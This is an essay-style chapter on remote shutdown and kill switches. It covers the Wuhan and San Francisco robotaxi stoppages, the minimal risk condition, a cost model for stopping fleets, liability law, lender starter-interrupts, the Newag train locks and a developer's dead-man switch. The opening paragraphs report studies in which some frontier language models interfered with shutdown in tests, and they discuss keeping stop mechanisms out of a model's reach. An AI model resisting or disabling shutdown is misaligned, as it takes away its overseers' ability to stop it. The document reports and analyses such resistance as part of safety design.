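Schlatter and colleagues (2026) found in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some models interfered with shutdown in tests. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this is weak evidence about what models would do when the stakes were catastrophic. Whoever is right, the stop button should bypass the model, because a model that has crashed can't obey a request to stop.

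The humanoid brake described earlier, which blocks the model's commands while the robot sits down, could run on a separate safety computer. The model should not be able to change that computer's software, send its heartbeats or lengthen its timeout.

This separation is easy to lose when a model can write code. In simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own Python programs to help control the robots. A model doing this on the computer that handled the stop button might disable the button by accident, for instance by using up the memory.

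Thorstad finds that technical proposals for making models accept shutdown reduce the models' performance. An independent stop also avoids this problem, but it protects people only from the machine it is fitted to. If the same model runs a hundred robots from a server, somebody still has to cut off the server or stop the other ninety-nine.

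## What a sudden stop does to passengers, bystanders and dependants

Stopping a hundred machines at once can do much more harm than stopping one machine on each of a hundred days, because the stopped machines block each other and need the same rescue crews. The best evidence comes from Wuhan and San Francisco, where fleets of driverless taxis came to a halt. Neither fleet was shut down deliberately, but a passenger stuck on an elevated road has much the same problem whatever stopped the car, so both cases give some idea of what a deliberate stop would do.

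### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had hundreds of cars in Wuhan. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March, police there began receiving reports that the cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a video in which a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police for help.

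One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was in a robotaxi that stopped on an elevated section of Wuhan's Third Ring Road, and a trip that should have taken 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Wang (2026) reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that nobody answered Lu's calls to customer service, and that after about 30 minutes a recorded message gave a "network issue" as the cause. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. It could apparently still drive, so it might have reached a safer place much earlier.

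FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes another passenger who waited ten minutes for staff who were due in five, according to the car's screen, then pressed the same emergency button and got through in about a dozen seconds. The agent told the passenger to get out. In 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a different passenger pressed the button repeatedly, but the system hung up each time, and the passenger reached someone only after more than 20 calls to customer service.

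Police reported no injuries. Videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis, and 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, mentions several such collisions. No official has published a count.

The cause is still uncertain. Police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure", and on 2 April a city transport official promised that the results of a full investigation would be made public. As of July, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the details, and in September FintecDaily reported that the company had still not explained the cause or what it had fixed.

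The most common explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that this was more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars stopped together. But a bad software update could also stop many cars together, so the timing doesn't rule out a software fault. If Zhu is right, every car that relied on the connection was in effect on the same dead-man switch, and a single fault on Baidu's side triggered it.

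Baidu's outage led Chinese regulators to stop issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles in April, so no company could add robotaxis or start in another city, according to anonymous sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Regulators gradually began issuing permits again after finishing an industry-wide safety review in late June, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Baidu's Wuhan service was down for about four months before returning in August to a few outlying districts. In one of them, customers could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car.

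### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

In San Francisco, the trouble began when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of the city and put out traffic lights. A Waymo robotaxi treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, as a human driver should, but it sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before going. The worker advises the car but does not take over the driving.

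This worked at most of the dark signals the cars encountered. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But the cars requested confirmation faster than staff could respond, and cars sat in the road while they waited. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, later told city supervisors that the cars had performed fairly well early in the blackout but had more difficulty as it continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

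An invented example shows how a company can have plenty of staff on most days and far too few on one. Suppose two operators support 100 cars, and each answer takes a minute. The number of cars they can keep moving is

answers per minute × minutes a car drives between requests.

On an ordinary day each car needs help every two hours, so the two operators could support 240 cars. In a blackout each car needs help every ten minutes, and they can keep only 20 of the 100 cars moving. The other 80 are stuck, each for about 40 minutes. Doubling the staff would still leave 60 stuck.

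Waymo told the supervisors in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or about one for every 43 cars. Presumably not all the operators work at once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had since updated its cars to handle dark junctions better and improved its staffing for major incidents. In the example, those changes lengthen the time between requests and raise the number of answers per minute. Waymo wouldn't say how many people it had added.

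According to the city's account, summarized in the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) record of that hearing, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, and people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) put the company's whole San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, so the 1,500 may be a count of stops of two minutes or more, with some cars counted more than once.

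Emergency dispatchers had trouble reporting the stopped cars because the surge that stopped the cars also tied up the people who could have moved them. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes.

These findings are worse than Waymo's early description. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company told state regulators in January that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but refused to give the number of stalled cars, calling it a trade secret. The findings also point to a different cause from the one several experts first suspected, which was that the blackout had taken down the mobile phone network. Network trouble may have contributed,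 but Waymo blames the backlog. Philip Koopman, the engineer who wrote about watchdog timers, told Fortune (2025) that it was an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

Waymo deliberately stopped its cars once that evening, after the mayor, Daniel Lurie, phoned its chief executive and asked for them to come off the streets. It paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Most passengers finished their trips first. Koopman complained that Waymo should have done this sooner. An early, orderly withdrawal would probably have prevented much of the harm, but it would also have left people looking for another way home while the city's trains were running a reduced service.

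Waymo's fixes have not ended such jams. On 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show in the Presidio, a San Francisco park, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Traffic lights did not cause this jam, so better handling of junctions where the lights are out would not have helped.

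### The minimal risk condition

The technical name for a self-driving car's safe state is a minimal risk condition. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which sets the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car may leave the traffic lane, drive itself back to a depot, or stop in its current path, so a car stopped in the middle lane can qualify.

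The definition concerns only the risk of a crash. A car that stops in a narrow street with its hazard lights flashing may be very unlikely to hit anything, so it can meet the definition even while blocking a fire engine.

It also concerns one vehicle at a time. Other cars can usually drive round one that stops at a junction, but when a car stops on each of the four approaches, nobody gets through, including the tow truck. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others. He points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that somebody may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult for a company whose system treats each car as independent.

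Smith had proposed a stricter definition almost four years earlier, in an article for Stanford CIS (2022). He distinguishes between the condition a car can reach and the one it should reach, given the road and the state of the vehicle apart from its self-driving system. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is acceptable. If a deer smashes the sensors and the car stops in the lane because it can no longer detect the shoulder, the self-driving system has failed, even if stopping was the best the system could do.

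Without that distinction, the minimal risk condition is whatever state the car can reach, so a badly designed car that can only stop dead in its lane always passes the test. Smith's version would require a car to stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road or a mechanical fault prevents it. His main worry about the proposal is that the self-driving system can't be cleanly separated from the rest of the car, because some parts, such as the brakes, serve both.

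By this standard both fleets did badly, since many of the cars seem to have been mechanically able to pull over. Even the stricter rule wouldn't be enough for a whole fleet, because a hundred cars that each correctly pull onto the hard shoulder of the same motorway would together block the lane that ambulances use.

Regulators are now writing rules about these stops. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Its drafters use the newer term "mitigated risk condition". SAE's *ADS* (2026) noted in April that the draft required manufacturers to report cars that failed to reach this condition, but not cars that reached it in an unsafe place. A manufacturer might therefore not have to report a car that made a controlled stop in the fast lane of an elevated road. In China, a mandatory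 national standard that reached its final draft on 16 June addresses the suspected cause of the Wuhan failure. It would require a self-driving system to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance by itself.

### Comparing the harm of stopping with the harm of continuing

Whoever can stop a machine has to weigh what might happen if it keeps running against what the stop itself will do. Let p be the chance that the machine is dangerous, C the harm that a stop would prevent if it is, and S the harm that the stop would cause. Stopping is the better choice when

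p·C > S.

If a faulty car would do 500 units of harm by continuing, and stopping it would do 2, stopping makes sense once the chance of a fault exceeds 2/500, or 0.4%.

Evidence that a machine is misbehaving raises p much more than the loss of a radio link does. A car that has just driven through a red light is probably dangerous, while one that has lost contact with its company may still have good brakes and sensors, though nobody can help if something else goes wrong. Stopping the disconnected car at once is sensible only where S is small, as it might be in a car park. On an elevated ring road at night, S is much larger, and the car would do better to drive on slowly to an exit.

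S also depends on how many machines stop. Suppose a company has 100 cars on the road and suspects that last night's update damaged their brakes. If the fault is real, each car would do 500 units of harm over the next hour, spread evenly. When n cars stop together, each stop does

2 + n/10

units of harm, because the jams get worse and the tow trucks take longer. One car stopping alone does 2.1 units, but 100 cars stopping together do 12 units each, or 1,200 in all.

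If there is a 1% chance that the fault is real, each car's expected harm from continuing is 5 units. A car that calculated only for itself would compare 5 with 2.1 and stop. If all 100 cars did the same, they would cause 1,200 units of harm in total, compared with an expected 500 if they had all continued.

The company could instead stop 15 cars every five minutes, with each group leaving the road before the next one stops:

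| Chance that the fault is real | Expected harm if all cars continue for the hour | If all stop at once | If 15 stop every five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 1,200 | 464 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 1,200 | 939 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 1,200 | 2,720 |

At 1%, stopping in groups is slightly better than carrying on and far better than stopping everything. At 20%, the cars still waiting to be stopped are too dangerous, and the company should stop them all at once despite the jam. Stopping them all becomes the better choice at about 7%. These numbers are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate any of them in the few minutes available, but it could work out beforehand roughly how many cars its crews can clear at once.

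Few companies have had to show that they can do this. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, think robotaxi companies should meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. The example supports their view, because doubling a fleet's size more than doubles the harm of a simultaneous stop. Koopman particularly fears a stop during an earthquake, which would strain the roads, the phone network and the ambulances at the same time.

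### People inside, nearby and far away

The inequality adds up everyone's harm regardless of who suffers it. With a remote shutdown, much of that harm falls on third parties, meaning people other than the switch's holder and its target.

Passengers, the people closest to a sudden stop, are the robotaxi company's customers, but they would be third parties to the dispute if a government stopped the fleet to pressure the company. An unlocked door helps them only if there is somewhere safe to stand outside. Passengers in Wuhan needed the car to get itself out of traffic and someone to answer the emergency call.

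People near the machine have less control. The drivers who ran into Baidu's stopped robotaxis had no connection with the company, and someone standing beside a humanoid robot that falls when its power goes off may have none with the robot's operator. Joseph Augusto, a ride-hailing driver, told California regulators that he was stuck in heavy rain behind a stalled Waymo car with no driver to talk to. A patient whose ambulance is delayed by a stopped robotaxi may be a mile away and never learn the cause.

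Dependants rely on what a machine does, though they may be nowhere near it. The children who used Moxie, Embodied's companion robot, had neither bought it nor agreed to its terms of service. But their parents had some warning, and later a way to keep the robot running. Warning often helps dependants more than it helps bystanders, because harm to dependants usually builds up over days or weeks.

Medical implants are an exception, because a patient can't set one aside and buy another. Replacing an implant may take surgery, so a month's notice that the service is ending may be of little use.

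Businesses that depend on AI models are starting to see themselves as dependants too. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a forced cut-off could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. Besides the AI Kill Switch Act, the article covers the AI Emergency Button Act, which a Republican congressman introduced in September, and the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which the US standards agency would write guidelines for controlling AI agents.

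Having a second company's model ready should work if one customer loses access. But if a regulator shuts down a popular model, thousands of customers will turn to the remaining companies in the same hour, and those companies may run out of capacity much as Waymo's operators did. A pharmacy that uses a model to process repeat prescriptions would be safer if its staff could still process the most urgent ones by hand, even if slowly.

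### Why the injured often can't recover their losses

*The Internet of Torts* (Rebecca Crootof, 2019) argues that US contract law and tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, together protect companies from claims by people hurt by a remote shutdown. The paper covers internet-connected devices that their makers can alter or switch off from a distance, such as cars, alarm systems and implants.

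Suppose a company switches off a family's burglar alarm by mistake, and a thief breaks in that night. The family agreed to terms of service that exclude liability for losses. The law usually implies a promise that goods will work, but the alarm itself isn't faulty. The online service behind it has stopped, and a court may decide that the promise doesn't cover services. If the terms also said that the company could disable the alarm remotely, the company will argue that the family consented.

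The family could try tort law instead. Product liability covers injuries from defective products, but an alarm that turned off on command worked as designed. To win a negligence claim, the family would have to show that the company had a duty to keep the alarm on and that its mistake caused the loss, which the company will blame on the thief. Crootof expects judges to apply these rules narrowly until they better understand how such injuries happen.

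Bystanders have signed no contract that could exclude their claims, but they also have none to enforce. The patient in the delayed San Francisco ambulance would need to prove that Waymo owed a duty to strangers who needed the road, and that the 40-minute delay made a medical difference. The drivers stuck behind the cars lost only time, and courts rarely award damages for that.

Crootof (2018) called for broader ideas of duty and causation, so that the law would hold companies responsible for harm they could have foreseen. The burglary might then count as the company's responsibility, because an alarm is meant to protect against break-ins. In *Accountability for the Internet of Torts*, she also proposes new product liability law and fiduciary duties, which are duties to put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. She points out that judges and legislators have changed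 tort law for new technology before. For example, they created the category of ultrahazardous activities, under which a company that uses explosives pays for the damage even if it was careful.

The most serious difficulty with her proposals is that a company afraid of lawsuits over shutdowns might leave a dangerous machine running. In principle, courts could avoid this by applying something like p·C > S. American judges have had a similar test for negligence since 1947, when Judge Learned Hand, in a case about a runaway barge, compared the burden of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Under that test, a company would be negligent if it stopped a machine when S was larger or failed to stop one when p·C was larger. Companies would still have some reason to fear lawsuits, because a court will hear from the person a shutdown injured but never from the people it saved, whom nobody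 can identify.

Fiduciary duties are poorly suited to protecting bystanders because they require a company to put its customer first. If a robotaxi passenger wants the car to hurry on through smoke, while the firefighters ahead want it to leave, the company would have to side with the passenger. An ordinary duty of care seems more useful for bystanders.

And liability does little to help customers if the company has no money. A successful lawsuit over Moxie would mostly have put the parents in a queue with Embodied's other creditors. For devices that people can't easily replace, it might be better to require insurance, or to make companies set aside the software and funds that someone else would need to keep the service running.

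The law has changed since Crootof wrote, fastest in Europe. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects in the updates they control. They can't exclude that liability in their terms of service, and injured bystanders can claim as well as customers. This removes several obstacles in the alarm example, though a claimant still has to show that the product was defective. The directive covers only injuries, damaged property and lost data, so a commuter who missed a day's work because a robotaxi stopped would still get no compensation.

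California has concentrated on clearing the road. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced rules that require companies to respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and let police cite them for their cars' traffic violations. Local emergency officials can declare an area off limits to driverless cars. A company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, and the state can restrict or suspend its permit if it doesn't comply.

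These rules treat leaving the area as the safe response to a fire, which is better than stopping there. But they work only if the car receives the order to leave. If a fleet has lost its connection, as the one in Wuhan may have, the order won't arrive, and firefighters will again have to move the cars themselves.

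## Shutdown as leverage over customers and employers

The robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan seems to have been unintentional, but some car lenders stop cars on purpose, because a borrower who can't drive to work will usually find the money for a late payment. Lawyers call this electronic self-help, which means disabling goods or software remotely to enforce a claim without first going to court. Courts have allowed it in some cases and punished it in others, depending largely on whether the other side knew about the switch.

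### Car loans and starter-interrupt devices

A starter-interrupt device puts a relay in the wiring that feeds a car's starter motor. When the device's modem receives the lender's command, the relay opens and the key no longer starts the engine. A running engine doesn't need its starter, so a properly installed device can't stop a moving car, but it can strand a driver who stalls at a junction.

Some older devices are dead-man switches. With each payment, the borrower gets a code to type into a keypad, and if the due date passes without a new code, the car won't start. This is much like a chip licence and has the same weakness, because the car also won't start if the lender forgets to send the code.

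According to insideARM's *CFPB Focuses on Junk Fees, Credit Reporting, and COVID-19 Relief Funds*, lenders sometimes require borrowers to have a device that can beep or keep the car from starting, much like the boxes in the Texas cars.

The device lets a lender make threats that it couldn't otherwise afford to carry out. Suppose repossessing a car costs $800 in towing, storage and auction fees. No sensible lender would spend that over a $150 instalment three days late, and the borrower knows it. Sending a shutdown command costs a few cents, and the lender can restart the car as soon as the money arrives, so disabling it is worthwhile even over a small debt.

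Borrowers can gain from this too, since a lender with a cheap way to collect can lend to people it would otherwise turn down. The economists Paul Gertler, Brett Green and Catherine Wolfram tested this in Uganda with school-fee loans secured by home solar systems. When the lender could lock the solar system after a missed payment, the default rate fell by 19 percentage points, and access to the loans raised school enrolment. The result may not carry over to cars, because losing electric light for a few evenings is less serious for a family than being unable to reach a hospital.

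In 2014 Mary Bolender of Las Vegas told the *New York Times* that her car wouldn't start when she needed to take her feverish daughter to the emergency room. She was three days behind on her payment, and the lender wouldn't let her drive again until she paid more than $389. Another Nevada borrower said that her car had cut out on a motorway. A relay in the starter circuit shouldn't be able to stop a moving car, but one wrongly wired into the ignition or the fuel pump could.

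The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 28, Fall 2022* lists "use of devices that interfered with driving" among the violations its examiners found at companies that collect car loan payments. insideARM reports that in some cases the companies had activated the devices in the cars of people who weren't behind on their payments. In 2023 the bureau sued one such company, USASF Servicing, alleging that it had wrongly disabled cars thousands of times.

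These actions concern misuse and don't treat the device as unlawful when a borrower really is in default. In that case, the limits come mainly from the loan contract and state law. Many states have no specific rule, but California has one for dealers that make their own car loans. The dealer must tell the buyer about the device in writing and give a warning ten days before using it, or five days before if the buyer pays weekly. The dealer must also give a final warning at least 48 hours before the shutdown and let the buyer start the car in an emergency for at least 24 hours after it.

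An emergency restart would have helped Bolender if she could have activated it herself, without waiting for someone at the lender to answer the phone. It would have done little about the payment, and she still couldn't have driven after the 24 hours ended, so a California dealer keeps most of its leverage over a borrower who needs a car for work. The advance warnings probably help that borrower more, because they give time to find the money, dispute the bill or arrange a lift.

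### The Newag trains

A borrower whose car won't start can usually guess that the lender disabled it. The Polish railway company Koleje Dolnośląskie had more trouble working out who was responsible when several of its trains failed to start after an overhaul in 2022.

Newag, a Polish manufacturer, delivered 11 Impuls trains to the railway in 2017. *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025), Newag's defence of its conduct, says that the railway invited bids for the overhaul in 2021 and chose SPS, an independent workshop, over Newag and one other bidder. Seven months after signing the contract, SPS still couldn't get the trains to run.

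According to Railtarget, a working Impuls also stopped when SPS coupled it to one of the dead trains for towing. Another Impuls stopped similarly at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half of these trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag attributed the problem to a "safety system" that the 20,000 pages of documentation didn't mention. SPS faced a penalty of several thousand złoty for each day of delay, so it hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish hackers experienced with this kind of software.

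Dragon Sector copied the software from the trains' onboard controllers and worked out what it did. The researchers say they found code that kept trains from starting under particular conditions, which varied from one train to another:

| What the code allegedly checked | When the train would fail to start |
|---|---|
| Movement | After standing still for more than 21 days |
| Location | After 10 days at the GPS coordinates of a competing workshop |
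| Distance | After 1 million kilometres |
| Parts | After somebody replaced certain components, which the code identified by serial number |
| Date | From 21 November, and again from 21 December |

The movement and location checks would mostly affect trains undergoing long repairs at another company's workshop. Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie* gives the figure of 10 days, and *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) gives the distance.

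The date check is the most revealing. According to Woźniak's *Newag admits*, an article critical of the company, train 31WE-015 locks every year on 21 November, unlocks on 1 December, locks again on 21 December and unlocks on 1 January. This is what would happen if a programmer wanted the train to stop from 21 November onwards but tested the day and the month separately, locking it whenever the day was at least 21 and the month at least 11. The day test would fail on 1 December, and both tests would fail on 1 January. An independent workshop was due to service this train in November 2021.

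Worn parts don't fail on set dates, so this is good evidence that somebody wrote the lock deliberately, but weaker evidence of who wrote it. Poland's computer emergency response team considered the researchers' conclusions trustworthy, but its assessment is not a court finding.

If the researchers are right, whoever wrote the code didn't need to send a stop command, because the controller would stop a train under conditions they had chosen in advance. Railway Supply's *Hacker scandal involving Newag trains* also describes information about the lock being sent to a mobile-network modem. Someone could have used that information to track which trains had locked, but it doesn't show that anyone could lock them remotely.

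Dragon Sector got most of the trains running again by changing a few values in the memory where the controller stores its settings. The researchers didn't change the program itself, because altered software would have needed full recertification before the trains could legally run on public tracks. They couldn't unlock 31WE-015 this way, since its lock depends on the current date instead of a stored value, and they left it as it was.

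Newag denies all of this and says its software has never contained anything meant to cause breakdowns or stop competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business, while breakdowns damage the reputation on which its sales of new trains depend. This is a fair point about motive, but it isn't decisive. Breakdowns that happened only at other companies' workshops would damage those companies' reputations first, and a railway that concluded only the manufacturer could do the work would pay it for decades.

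Newag has also suggested that competitors or hackers tampered with the software. This fits badly with the order of events, because SPS hired Dragon Sector after the trains had failed to start, and with Newag's own lawsuit, in which it states that the researchers installed no modified software on the trains. When Woźniak asked how Newag's technicians had unlocked trains themselves, a spokesperson replied that they had restored the "integrity" of the systems, but did not explain further.

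Newag sued SPS and Dragon Sector in Warsaw in 2024. Krechetov and Savenkova describe claims of defamation and copyright infringement, while Woźniak, writing after the first hearing that August, describes a copyright case for almost six million złoty (about €1.4 million). The case isn't mainly about who wrote the locks. Newag asked for the whole trial to be held in private, and the judge refused.

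Dragon Sector had to decompile the software to study it, turning machine code back into something a person can read. Neither the researchers nor SPS had a licence from Newag. The European Union's Court of Justice had already ruled in *Top System* that the lawful purchaser of a program may decompile it to correct errors, including by disabling a function that interferes with the program's proper working. Newag replies that Dragon Sector corrected no error because it only changed a stored value. This reply seems weak, since nobody could have known which value to change without reading the program.

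Newag's other argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that the railway never acquired a licence for the control software, so nobody involved was a lawful purchaser of it. A court would have to decide whether buying a train includes the right to use, and therefore to repair, the software it needs to move. The answer would also matter to buyers of buses and robots.

Newag says the Polish antitrust office declined to open a case in 2022 because it saw the dispute as a matter for the civil courts. Antitrust and law-enforcement authorities took up the dispute after the accusations became public at the end of 2023, according to Rollingstock World's *Newaggate*. SPS was meanwhile preparing a counterclaim seeking an apology and compensation for the time the trains stood idle.

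There appears to have been no ruling on the locks by early 2026, so the claim that Newag locked its customers' trains remained an allegation. In its accounts for 2025, Newag (2026) describes three legal cases with decisions that year, two about an agent's commission and one about a supplier's unpaid bill. The Impuls dispute isn't among them. The note describing them covers money the company set aside for likely losses, so the omission doesn't prove that the suit is still open.

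### Davis Lu's dead-man switch

An earlier example described an invented engineer who tied a fleet of robots to her own work account. Davis Lu, a software developer in Texas, used a similar scheme against a real employer, a company based in Beachwood, Ohio. Prosecutors haven't named the company, but The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing a local news site, identifies it as the power-management company Eaton.

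Lu had worked there since 2007. A reorganisation in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and his access to the company's systems, and he began to sabotage them. By August 2019 he had planted code that crashed servers by creating new tasks without ending old ones, and had deleted colleagues' profile files.

He also wrote a dead-man switch named "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's user accounts. The switch did nothing as long as Lu's account was active. When the company disabled the account on 9 September 2019, the code locked out everyone else, affecting thousands of users around the world.

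The official accounts differ slightly on what had happened to Lu that day. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Convicted of Sabotaging his Employer's Computer Systems and Deleting Data* says the switch went off when he lost his job. The department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* says the company had placed him on leave and asked for his laptop. The later account is probably right, since both releases say his employment ended in October 2019. The code made no distinction between a dismissal and a suspension, and would presumably also have triggered if an administrator had disabled the account by mistake.

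In March 2025 a federal jury in Cleveland convicted Lu of intentionally damaging protected computers, which carries a maximum of ten years in prison. On 21 August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release. The company had lost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The court would decide later how much he must repay, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*. The case also covered the server crashes and the deleted files, so it doesn't show what sentence he would have received for the switch alone.

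The switch gave Lu no leverage over his employer. None of the releases mentions a demand or a warning, and a company can't consider a switch it doesn't know about when deciding whether to dismiss someone. Lu could have gained bargaining power only by telling his employer about the switch, which would have given the company a chance to remove the code and might also have exposed him to an extortion charge.

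### What US creditors may disable

Nothing in the Justice Department's accounts suggests that Lu's employer owed him anything. A creditor with an unpaid debt has a much better legal position. Section 9-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model commercial law that US states have adopted with variations, applies to loans secured by particular goods. If the borrower defaults, the lender can take the goods or, without removing them, "render equipment unusable". The lender doesn't have to go to court first, as long as it can act without breaching the peace.

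Legislators wrote that last condition for repossessions carried out in person. In a typical dispute, a court asks whether the person who came for the goods broke a lock, threatened anyone, or carried on after the owner told them to stop. A lender can send a remote command without meeting or confronting the owner. If it disabled a combine harvester the day before a storm, the farmer might lose far more than if a tow-truck driver had taken the machine in January. A court could still find a breach of the peace if the shutdown put someone in danger, but the usual test gives a judge little guidance.

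"Equipment" in the code doesn't include goods that people buy mainly for personal or family use. The rule therefore covers a business's tractor or robot arm more clearly than Bolender's car. For the car, a lender has to rely on the loan contract and its right to repossess.

Software suppliers have used the same tactic, and US courts have looked closely at what customers had agreed to. In *American Computer Trust Leasing v. Jack Farrell Implement Co.*, a company had remotely switched off the software it supplied to farm-equipment dealers when they stopped paying. A federal court in Minnesota sided with the supplier in 1991 because its contracts gave it the right to switch the software off, and an appeals court agreed the following year.

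A New York court decided the other way in 1992, in *Werner, Zaroff, Slotnick, Stern & Askenazy v. Lewis*. A programmer had written software that a law firm used to track insurance claims. He had secretly included an instruction that shut it down when the firm reached claim number 56789, apparently to make the firm pay for a repair. The court awarded the firm its costs and punitive damages.

The dealers had missed payments and signed contracts that let the supplier cut them off, but the law firm had not agreed to anything like that. If a court found that Newag had written the locks in its trains, the case would look much more like the law firm's, since nobody has suggested that the railway was behind on its payments.

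Contracts between supplier and customer don't protect others who depend on the software, a gap that Crootof described in US law generally. A 1999 model law, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, tried to address this. It would have allowed a software supplier to use electronic self-help only if the customer had separately agreed to it and received 15 days' notice. The supplier also couldn't use it if it had reason to know that doing so would cause substantial harm to public health or safety, or grave harm to the public interest affecting third parties. The drafters later banned the practice entirely, but only Virginia and Maryland adopted the act.

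### The German battery ruling

Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a stricter view than the Minnesota court, even though the contract in its case also spelled out the supplier's right. Some drivers had bought electric cars but leased the batteries from a French bank, whose standard terms let it remotely stop a battery from charging if it ended the lease early for good cause. A consumer association sued to stop the bank from using this clause. On 26 October 2022 (XII ZR 89/21), the court held that the clause was invalid, at least against consumers, because it put them at an unreasonable disadvantage. The law firm Noerr summarizes the court's reasons in *German Federal Court of Justice*.

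One of them concerns who must go to court. If a customer keeps a leased object after the lease ends, the owner ordinarily has to sue to get it back, and the customer goes on using it in the meantime. Under the clause, the bank could block the battery immediately, and a customer who thought the bank had no right to end the lease would have to sue to get the car moving again.

A remote shutdown can decide a dispute before a judge hears it. The court pointed to customers who reduce or withhold payments, for instance because the battery is faulty. They may have every right to do so, but they would always risk the bank ending the lease and blocking the battery.

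A rough calculation shows how strong the pressure is. Let D be the amount in dispute, q the customer's chance of winning, L the customer's loss for each day without the car, and t the number of days until a court orders the bank to unblock the battery. If the customer can't recover that loss afterwards, and leaving legal fees aside, it is worth holding out only when

q·D > L·t.

Suppose a driver withholds €40 a month for a year, €480 in total, because the battery has lost much of its range. The driver has a 90% chance of winning in court and pays €25 a day to hire another car during the shutdown. Holding out is worth at most €432, and hire costs reach that amount in a little over 17 days. If the court takes three weeks, the driver does better to pay the bank, despite very probably being right. If the bank had to sue instead, the driver would have no hire costs and could afford to wait.

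The bank was understandably worried that people would keep using its batteries, and wearing them out, without paying. The court answered that the owner of a leased object normally bears this risk. German law already lets the owner claim compensation from someone who returns a leased object late, and the bank could also ask for a deposit.

Lenders have most reason to dislike this part of the ruling. Compensation is worth little if the customer has no money, which may well be why the lease ended. A deposit protects the bank better but excludes people who can't pay one, and they are the borrowers most likely to benefit from the kind of lending the Ugandan experiment tested. The court's rule protects people in dispute with a lender, but other customers may pay for it through higher prices.

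The court's other main reason was that the clause let the bank disable more than it owned. The bank owned only the battery, and the customer owned the car, which was worth much more. Each battery was specific to its manufacturer and linked to the car, so the customer generally couldn't replace a blocked one with another make, and blocking it made the whole car useless.

This second reason wouldn't help most borrowers with starter-interrupt devices, because their lenders have a claim on the whole car. It would help a factory that owned a robot arm and rented only its software. The software supplier could otherwise collect a small monthly bill by stopping an expensive machine it doesn't own.

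Advance notice might not save such a clause. Kainer and Halkenhäuser wrote an exercise for German law students about a battery lease that requires the lessor to announce the block 14 days ahead. Two weeks would give a driver time to find a lawyer or another car. But the driver, not the lessor, would still have to sue, and the block would still disable a car the lessor did not own, so on the court's reasoning the notice would fix neither problem.

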